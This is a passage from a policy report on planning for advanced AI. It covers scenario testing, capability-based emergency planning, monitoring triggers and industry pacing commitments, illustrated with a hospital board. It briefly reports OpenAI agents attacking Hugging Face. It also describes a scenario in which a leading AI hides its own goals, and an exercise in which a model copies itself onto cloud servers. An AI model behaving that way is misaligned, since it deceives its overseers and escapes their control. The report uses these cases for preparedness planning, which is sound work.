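4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse.

The first criterion restricts action to cases where L is large, and the third keeps c small. The others cover costs that critics say the asymmetry argument ignores. Fist and colleagues also argue that these critics have their own reason to prepare early. If AI causes serious disruption and governments have no plan, frightened voters may demand something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that governments that neglect resilience may later resort to more onerous and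 less effective measures.

One of the report's 23 recommendations is that Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI for the US government, at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed that budget for a staff of 184. If the money had a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing a loss of $84 billion, it would pay for itself. The staff would be useful even if research never became fully automated, so the proposal easily meets the third criterion. It does less well on the fifth because the institute's staff also want CAISI to place its people inside AI companies and fund some of the companies' safety work. An agency that pays the firms it evaluates may become reluctant to criticise them.

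The first recommendation is that AI companies voluntarily publish more about how far they have automated their research. This would cost the public almost nothing and would provide the evidence that makes waiting worthwhile. But it conflicts with the fourth criterion, because a secretive rival would learn from the progress an open company disclosed. The institute thinks leading companies already know most of the general technical information, which limits the damage but also suggests that the valuable information is in the details they keep secret.

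The second recommendation avoids that problem by making some disclosure compulsory, including reports of dangerous incidents. According to the institute, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This rule meets the fourth criterion better than voluntary publication does because it would cover careless developers as well as cautious ones. Writing a report also does little to slow anyone's use of AI.

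### What the two sides still dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor would support much of this. They call several kinds of resilience policy "no regret", including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to them, even suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, since that makes slowing down defences more dangerous while adversaries speed up their attacks.

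The agreement does not extend to openness. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition and cautiously support open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For someone who thinks such a system could exist within a few years, that objection is decisive, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It matters little to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea.

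The two sides also value a short delay differently. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so they infer that restrictions can't achieve much. People who fear a sudden jump in capability might regard those months as the best chance to fix hospital networks. There is some room for compromise, because Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders useful time if governments do it well.

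Even the label "low-regret" is open to dispute. The institute's list includes tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, which it says would give the United States more time to manage the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the existing chip controls modest, but much less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan themselves say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

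These disputes stem from a disagreement about who has to prove their case. Thompson argues that even AI's developers can't foresee how its risks will emerge, and that governments should therefore be able to stop companies from releasing products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for any restriction that comes before evidence of harm, and ask its supporters to say in advance where they would stop. More accurate timelines wouldn't resolve this, since two people could agree that p is 20% and still disagree about how much freedom to give up in response.

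The measures that both sides support have made little progress. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

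## Testing plans against several futures

The hospital board needed a probability of early AI to decide whether a copy of its records was worth buying. It can test much of the rest of its plan without that probability, by describing several futures and working out where the plan would fail. Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows what can happen when planners prepare for only one future.

### The wrong pandemic

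The UK had long planned for influenza. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, she found that the influenza plan dated from 2011, was outdated and fell out of use almost as soon as officials needed it. No exercise had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

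Hallett thought officials could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen causing a pandemic, and did not accept that the disease was unforeseeable. Contact tracing is less useful against influenza because it spreads quickly, so a plan for influenza gave officials little reason to prepare for tracing. If they had also considered a virus that spread more slowly, they would have had to ask how many contacts the country could trace in a day.

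The recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* include ending reliance on single "reasonable worst-case scenarios". More scenarios would not have solved everything. Hallett also criticised the "labyrinthine" complexity of the institutions responsible for emergency planning, and health services were already close to or beyond full capacity.

Mengesha and colleagues think the UK's risk register has a similar weakness for AI. Besides the two-year limit, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that officials consider less likely than one in 100,000 a year, so officials need to put a likelihood on events that nobody knows how to estimate. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years, rather than one that could cause a sudden emergency. The government has since begun to fill this gap. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences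 against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that the government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty. It dates from 2003, when *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Planners test a strategy against a very large number of plausible futures, usually on a computer, and look for the ones in which it fails. They then change the strategy and test it again, aiming for one that does acceptably well in nearly all the futures, even if it is not the best in any.

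In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) warned that when uncertainty makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis unworkable, people often do nothing or make matters worse. They recommended policies with a built-in way to change. Their climate example is a "safety valve" that keeps emissions falling but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

The hospital group can use a small version of the method for its medical secretaries' course. The table gives invented five-year costs in millions of pounds, including temporary staff if the group trains too few people and redundancy payments if it trains too many. Regret is a plan's cost minus that of the cheapest plan in the same future.

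| Plan | Slow AI progress | Fast progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the course for five years | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Close the course now | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Approve places each year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In every future tested, yearly approval costs at most £2 million more than the cheapest plan, though it is never the cheapest itself. A board that wanted to limit its regret would choose it.

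The board should then look for a future in which yearly approval fails. Applicants might avoid a course that could close the following spring. If half the places stayed empty and AI progress was slow, the cost could rise from £3 million to £9 million. The plan's largest regret would then be £7 million, the worst of the three plans. The group could reduce this risk by promising that every trainee who starts the course can finish it. The table alone would not have shown that the plan needed this promise.

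### Five scenarios for 2030

Few organisations have the staff to model thousands of futures, but they can borrow a smaller set. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five to test their policies against. The office built them from six "critical uncertainties":

- capability: how quickly AI improves and at what;
- distribution and model access: who builds the best systems and who can use them;
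- security: whether AI stays under control and how far criminals and hostile states can exploit it;
- adoption: how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone;
- labour displacement: whether AI replaces workers or helps them;
- global cooperation: whether countries agree on rules or race each other.

The scenarios follow three paths for AI capabilities, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued at its present rate or taken off. If progress slows, AI is better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues at its present rate, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

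| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The scores are rough judgements, and the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in one place and a 2 in another.

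The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or contradictory combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs. It rewrote all the scenarios but kept most of their themes.

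The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

### A retraining programme in three futures

The UK government has a large AI training programme that could be tested against several futures. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, described a goal of teaching AI skills to 10 million people by 2030, almost a third of the workforce, including two million in small and medium-sized businesses. By April 2026 the programme had delivered 1.7 million courses, though one person may take several.

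In Slow Burn, the programme works fairly well. Most office workers keep their jobs but spend more of the day directing AI agents and checking the results, so a course in using AI is useful. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff and fields such as accountancy and customer service. Those who lose their jobs often have to take much lower-paid work, and the course does little for them. AI adoption is also concentrated in well-resourced firms, so many of the two million people in smaller businesses may learn skills their employers never use.

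Transformation Economy is a much harder scenario. From 2029 large employers automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find another. The new jobs mostly require physical skill or human contact. A course in using AI for office work would prepare people for jobs that are disappearing, while training for care or construction takes longer and needs instructors and workplaces. If the government waited until 2029 to create these training places, it would have to pay for them while income tax revenue was falling and more people needed help. If the programme only helped people who had lost a job, it would also miss school leavers who cannot find a first one.

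In Take-Off, again only half of displaced workers find new jobs, but the economy grows rapidly and more of the income goes to people who own assets. Retraining could still move some workers into jobs done in person, but support for people without work would matter more. A programme funded by taxes on wages could run short of money even during a boom. Many of the people still employed approve AI recommendations they barely understand, and the leading AI system is hiding goals of its own. Courses that only encouraged people to use AI more would add to the danger. Staff would need to know when to stop an AI agent and have their managers' permission to do it.

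The government could train its 10 million people on time in all three futures, even though half of the displaced workers would be unemployed in two of them. It would learn more by also counting how many displaced workers had jobs a year after their course. It could design training for care and construction now and expand it later if office jobs disappeared. The figure of one half is an assumption, so planners should also try a quarter and three quarters.

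AI Futures, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a stricter test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). Supporters of a policy have to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and the group thinks many proposals for dealing with AGI would fail this test. For example, a supporter of retraining would have to explain who teaches the bookkeepers laid off in spring 2029, and how those bookkeepers pay the rent while they retrain. A good writer can make almost any policy succeed in a scenario, so an opponent should write one too.

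### Asking what an organisation must be able to do

Capability-based planning also starts with scenarios, but it produces a list of things an organisation must be able to do. The hospital group, for instance, might need to be able to isolate a ward's computers at night, whoever or whatever is attacking them. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues adapted the approach to national AI emergencies.

They first chose four kinds of threat: people losing control of AI, AI concentrating power in few hands, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each threat they set three yes-or-no questions before collecting any scenarios. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers give eight combinations, including some where nobody intends harm, so the planners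 have to consider accidents as well as attacks. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe.

Next they listed 65 capabilities, each defined as a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that a government can cut off AI systems already in use.

They then rated capabilities against each scenario, beginning with three gates, each of which a capability either passes or fails:

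- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government put it to use in time without having prepared it?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

Raters score the capability on two scales from 1 to 3, one for how effective it would be and one for how much harm it would do to others. They first have to find the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know about the problem, agree to act and be able to reach the target. Otherwise they could easily credit officials with stopping an AI system before anyone had noticed it was dangerous.

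Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities by calculating the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. The no-regret rule counts scenarios in which the capability is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and scores no more than 2 for harm to others. The worst-case insurance rule counts only scenarios in the most severe class in which the capability is necessary and has an effectiveness of at least 2.

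A hospital could apply both rules to two of its own capabilities. The ratings here are invented, with severity rising from 1 to 3.

| Scenario | Severity | Reach every department head within an hour | Disconnect all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier shuts down the appointments agent | 1 | Helps, no harm | Not applicable |
| Agent sends patients the wrong test results | 1 | Helps, no harm | Helps, severe harm to other care |
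| Attackers lock one hospital's records | 2 | Helps, no harm | Decisive and necessary, some harm |
| Attackers spread through all three hospitals | 3 | Barely helps | Decisive and necessary, some harm |

Under the no-regret rule, reaching department heads counts in three of the four scenarios, and disconnecting the networks counts in two. Under worst-case insurance, only disconnecting the networks counts. The board can see what it would give up by choosing one rule over the other.

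### The pilot's results

Mengesha and colleagues applied five rules to the national ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both kinds of coordination, ranked highest under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

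They infer that a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. But the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. For instance, any applicable capability that passes the rule against harming others also passes the no-regret rule. The rankings would probably have been somewhat similar whatever the ratings were.

All but one of the 13 rated capabilities usually had to be prepared in advance. This need was greatest in scenarios where people lost control of AI. In those scenarios, a government could not have improvised a capability in time in 62% of the cases where it would have been useful, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the response would fail if any of the 12 were missing. If that is right, a government that builds only half of the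 capabilities may gain very little protection.

These numbers come from a small trial in which the team themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They call the numbers illustrative. Completing the ratings with several experts would take thousands of judgements, many about actions no government has ever attempted. The team tried using language models as raters, but acknowledge that someone would first have to check the models' answers against those of experts.

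The case for coordination depends little on the pilot. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which AI companies and foreign regulators it can already call on. Both steps require few resources. They cite Chatham House's finding that officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, but had needed them beforehand.

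### Who chooses the futures

Both methods depend on which scenarios the planners include. Of the 15 scenarios that shaped the United States' list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, and planners were still using the list long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues fix their yes-or-no questions in advance so that others can see what they have varied, but another team might have chosen different questions. Their library also leans towards rapid progress. Every scenario in it could occur in at least two of the British government's five futures, but most could not occur in Slow Burn.

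The first British set had a different imbalance, apparently towards bad outcomes. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". The five scenarios still omit a future in which AI is highly capable but little used, which the office accepts is possible. They generally assume that better AI leads to wider use, and none with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The board should write the missing scenario itself, because that future would be especially dangerous for the hospital group, which could face attackers with excellent AI while its own budget or regulators kept its defences out of date.

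Scenarios also go out of date. In Slow Burn, the slowest scenario, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Five months after the scenarios appeared, AI could already complete software tasks that would take about a working week, though only half the time, according to press reports of METR's results. On software at least, AI is already close to the level that Slow Burn describes for 2030.

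### Spending without probabilities

A list of futures doesn't tell a finance director how much to spend on each. A plan that leaves out probabilities also still makes assumptions about them. When Mengesha and colleagues count the share of scenarios in which a capability helps, they give each scenario the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Adding ten minor cyberattacks to the library would change the ranking even if the real risks stayed the same. They acknowledge that their ratings produce an order of priority, not a budget. Financial cost barely affects the ratings, so a phone list and a new national laboratory could do equally well under the no-regret rule.

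Planners can still use probabilities at the end, to work out how likely a future would have to be to change their decision. In the example of the secretaries' course, suppose that fast and very fast progress are equally likely. Yearly approval then has the lowest expected cost if the chance of slow progress is between about 27% and 71%. The board should fund the course for five years if the chance is higher, and close it now if the chance is lower. Two board members who put the chance at 35% and 65% would vote for the same plan despite disagreeing sharply about AI. They would have to argue about the forecast if their estimates were 20% and 80%, because they would then favour different plans.

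### Whether the scenarios change decisions

There is good evidence that British officials have used the AI scenarios, but much less evidence that the scenarios have changed what they do. The Government Office for Science reports that departments widely used the first set to test policies. In its main example, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted three scenarios and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the scenarios were credible. The detailed case study doesn't name a policy that the department changed as a result.

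The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it took highly capable AI for granted. That assumption may be right, but it excluded both futures in which progress slows. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care, and a department that had spent heavily on them would have wasted money. Planners who leave slow progress out of their tests are unlikely to find that mistake.

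Scenario tests can be simple. The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour session in which staff tested their plans against an earlier set of scenarios about wireless technology, to help decide which plans to prioritise. Getting officials to use the results seems harder. The Government Actuary's Department's *Cross-government roundtable explores climate scenarios* reports that eight public bodies met in 2026, partly to discuss what stops departments from using climate scenarios more widely. The Government Office for Science's *foresight projects* page lists criteria for starting new work, which draw on lessons from earlier projects and include whether somebody in government has a clear use for the work.

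Later spending is poor evidence that the five scenarios influenced ministers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. This research would be useful in all five, so ministers might have funded it even if they had not read the scenarios.

The hospital board can check whether its own test makes a difference by asking each member to write down, before the December meeting, how they would vote on the workforce plan. The board would then spend two hours testing the plan against Slow Burn, Take-Off and its own scenario of strong attackers and outdated defences. If nobody changes their vote or asks for an amendment, the chief operating officer should choose harder scenarios next time or stop holding the sessions.

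## Monitoring progress and deciding in advance when to act

The hospital group's plan for 2027 postpones replacing all its old scanners. But if attackers get much better AI quickly, the group will need new scanners soon, and suppliers may take a year to deliver and install them. The board therefore has to decide in December what would make it place the order.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that prompts an organisation to review a plan or start a measure. To work, it needs an indicator, a threshold, someone who measures the indicator, someone with authority to act, and a response that can be ready in time. The hospital group's trigger might look like this (the details are invented).

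| Part | Scanner trigger |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of software task that the best AI systems complete half the time |
| Threshold | 20 hours |
| Measurement | METR publishes the figure; the group's head of computer security checks it |
| Authority | The chief operating officer may sign an order that the board has already approved |
| Response | Replace scanners that no longer receive security updates, which takes 12 months |

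Planners can easily forget to give someone the authority to act when a threshold is reached. If the chief operating officer has to wait for a board meeting and then run a tender, the group will not have the scanners in time, however carefully it chose the threshold.

The indicator is only a rough guide to the danger. METR tests AI mostly on software work, whereas the board wants to know whether attackers can get into its machines. A criminal who can easily try again also doesn't need AI that succeeds half the time, because three independent attempts with a 20% chance of success each give a 49% chance that at least one works. Reports of AI-run break-ins at other hospitals would be better evidence, but they would come later, so the group should watch both the indicator and the reports.

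Mengesha and colleagues suggest an exercise to help a government find gaps in its triggers. Officials imagine that an unreleased AI model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today. They then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is.

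### How early a trigger must fire

Suppose a capability doubles every d months and the response takes r months. The capability will double r/d times while people prepare the response. If it starts at level C, by the end it will have reached:

C × 2^(r/d)

The response is in time only if this is no higher than the dangerous level, D. The trigger must therefore fire by the time the capability reaches:

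C = D / 2^(r/d)

An illustrative danger level is tasks of 160 hours, or about four working weeks. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in the 12 months before the new scanners are working, so the trigger must be set at 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow about 3.3 times, and the trigger can be set at about 49 hours.

Both levels are above 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could measure reliably, and METR reports that AI's research abilities are still getting harder to measure. A planner could easily choose the right threshold and still be unable to tell whether AI had crossed it.

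Press reports in November put the task length at about 40 hours. If it doubles every four months, AI passed the 20-hour threshold around July and will reach 160 hours in eight months, four months before scanners ordered now would be ready. If it doubles every seven months, the board must order within about two months. A board that finds the faster rate plausible should stop watching this indicator and buy the scanners, or find protection that takes less time to put in place.

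A mistake about the danger level has a fairly small effect on when the board must act. If the true level were 80 hours, the board would have to act one doubling earlier, which is four or seven months depending on the doubling rate. Measurement errors matter about as much. According to the LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data, a systematic error could shift the results by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of warning at the faster rate.

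The board has more control over r. If it chose the scanners and agreed a price in advance, it might cut its response time from 12 months to four, and it could then set the trigger at 80 hours. Governments usually need much longer. If a law took three years to pass and enforce, work on it would have to start when AI could do tasks of about 19 minutes, a level AI had already passed by early 2025.

The rule assumes a steady doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will shrink during the response, so planners should use the shortest one they find credible. They should also decide what would make them stand down. For instance, if the task length failed to double in a year, the group could postpone any orders it had not signed.

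### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues propose five areas for governments to track. They chose each one because it bears on a question that divides forecasters or affects national security.

| Area | What to track | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests that AI cannot pass from memory | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
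| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI largely does; AI's part in finding new directions | Large gains in programming; people still set the strategy |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and use beyond pilot projects | Some workers more productive; no visible effect in national statistics |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether more computing still improves AI | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading training run |
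| Sensitive capabilities | Official tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

A hospital group would get most of what it needs from two of these areas, using tests of cyber capabilities to plan its security and evidence of productivity in hospitals to plan its staffing. It could leave tracking the cost of training runs to others.

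Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of events that should make planners revise any assumption that AI is far off: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither seems remote. If the press reports are right, and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will succeed at two-week tasks half the time by about March 2027. According to Anthropic, Claude already led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, but leading work under supervision may not count as automating it. Planners who adopt the second trigger should first agree on whose definition and measurements they'll use.

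### Why a yearly review is too slow

The parts of RAND's assessment that dealt with capability quickly became outdated. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. By September 2026, Epoch AI considered the hardest tier saturated, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with a limited ability to carry out complex operations. An organisation that read the assessment in March and planned its next review for the following March would have missed both developments.

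The warning rule makes the effect of infrequent reviews easy to calculate. AI may cross a threshold the day after a review, so planners should add the interval between reviews to the response time. The table shows the results for the scanners, again with a danger level of 160 hours.

| Time between reviews | Threshold if task length doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 7 months |
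|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 hours | 44 hours |
| 3 months | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 months | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

With yearly reviews and the faster rate, the board would have to act at a time horizon of 2.5 hours, only slightly above the two hours and 17 minutes METR gave as an example for GPT-5. It would then be spending money in response to what 2025-era AI could do, long before it could tell whether the danger was real.

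The hospital group should review its triggers every three months. Monthly reviews would let it wait a little longer before acting, but new measurements don't arrive every month and the reports would take up staff time. The head of computer security should also be able to call an immediate review after a serious AI incident at another hospital or a sudden jump in METR's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend something closer to continuous monitoring, tracking several indicators in real time, which is reasonable for a government or an AI developer that may have to respond to a new capability within days.

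### Whether capability milestones change policy

Sarma and colleagues want triggers for reassessment, but they advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and gained users extremely quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They explain that people find it hard to specify a capability threshold in advance and argue about its importance once AI has reached it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

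Events in 2026 support their historical account. In a podcast recorded after November's midterm elections, Wiblin judged that two events, neither of them a test score, had done the most to build support for AI legislation in Congress: the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

The history can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have ignored the earlier milestones because nobody had committed them to act. Leaders who wait until a capability appears to decide how to respond will be under pressure from customers, investors and rivals. Mengesha and colleagues point out that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary commitments to restraint unless someone verifies and enforces them.

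Organisations have the strongest reason to commit to a response in advance when it is cheap or reversible, or when the people deciding would profit from carrying on. A hospital can safely commit to funding night security cover automatically once a threshold is reached, since it can end the contract later, but it should not close a training course automatically because of a test score, since that is harder to undo. An AI developer has a direct interest in deciding that its newest model is safe enough to sell, so outsiders have good reason to want its response fixed beforehand.

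### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system turns out to have a stated dangerous capability. An organisation can make one without predicting when the capability will appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted early versions when Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his example, if a developer found that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help.

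Developers have since built these promises into safety frameworks, which require stricter safeguards at more dangerous levels of capability. Mengesha and colleagues find that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to harmonise and enforce the thresholds. A government would also need its own commitments, with people, money and legal powers in place well before AI reached the threshold.

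Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason for such an exception is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the exception removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

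Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level in its framework for cyber capability. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received access to the full cyber capabilities.

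The threshold did change what OpenAI did, at some expense. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged the safeguards itself, and it went from its first warning to a release in 27 days. The warning also came more than three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company paused training again in September in response to another incident. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

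Both companies' experience suggests that voluntary commitments can produce short pauses and restricted releases, but it gives little reason to expect a long halt while a rival is close behind.

### Proposals to change the timeline

Most organisations can only prepare for advanced AI, but developers and governments can also try to change when it arrives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter to the US government from AI company employees, has 1,386 signatories. It calls for international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would need, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The employees wanted society to have the option of gaining more time, because no company or country can easily slow down alone. One signatory added that this would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

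Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed slower development within nine hours.

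In November he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great and companies can build it safely. Two of his five principles, set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would slow development directly. Developers would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Authorities could also stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safeguards did not match its capabilities. This would turn the if-then commitment into law and take the decision to stop away from the developer.

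Anthropic has started with a smaller version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company will wait longer if its security and alignment have not improved enough by then. It chose this delay nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, and its rivals did not have to do the same.

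OpenAI prefers shared limits on capability. In a post on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not name the first limit or a starting date. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options for the next piece of text.

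Perplexity is useful because a company can track it during training, before it knows what a model can do. But companies calculate it differently, as Pachocki acknowledges. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so OpenAI is right to want other tests too. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the company's admission that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

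Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which governments would first specify the point at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A hospital might gain from this, because developers would put more effort into products it could use. The proposal depends on preparation, because nobody can yet reliably measure how automated AI research is or verify that a rival has complied.

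AI Futures proposes a much more ambitious plan, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, shortly before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. Countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI computing power. AI Futures presents the plan mainly as a recommendation and does not expect events to go this way. So far the United States has set up an incident hotline with China, which is much less than inspecting each other's AI research.

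### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the developers' proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks Anthropic should stop the car. He supposes that recursive self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day delay for each generation would then add only 84 days, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540. The actual delay would be shorter under either rule, because developers could continue research with older models while they waited.

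Outsiders also cannot check what Anthropic has done. The company told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the delay. It also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait.

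Evaluators inside the companies might solve part of this problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes them but says developers have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect commercial secrets. He also worries that compulsory tests and audits may have little force, and thinks Anthropic should take the lead in explaining how to strengthen them.

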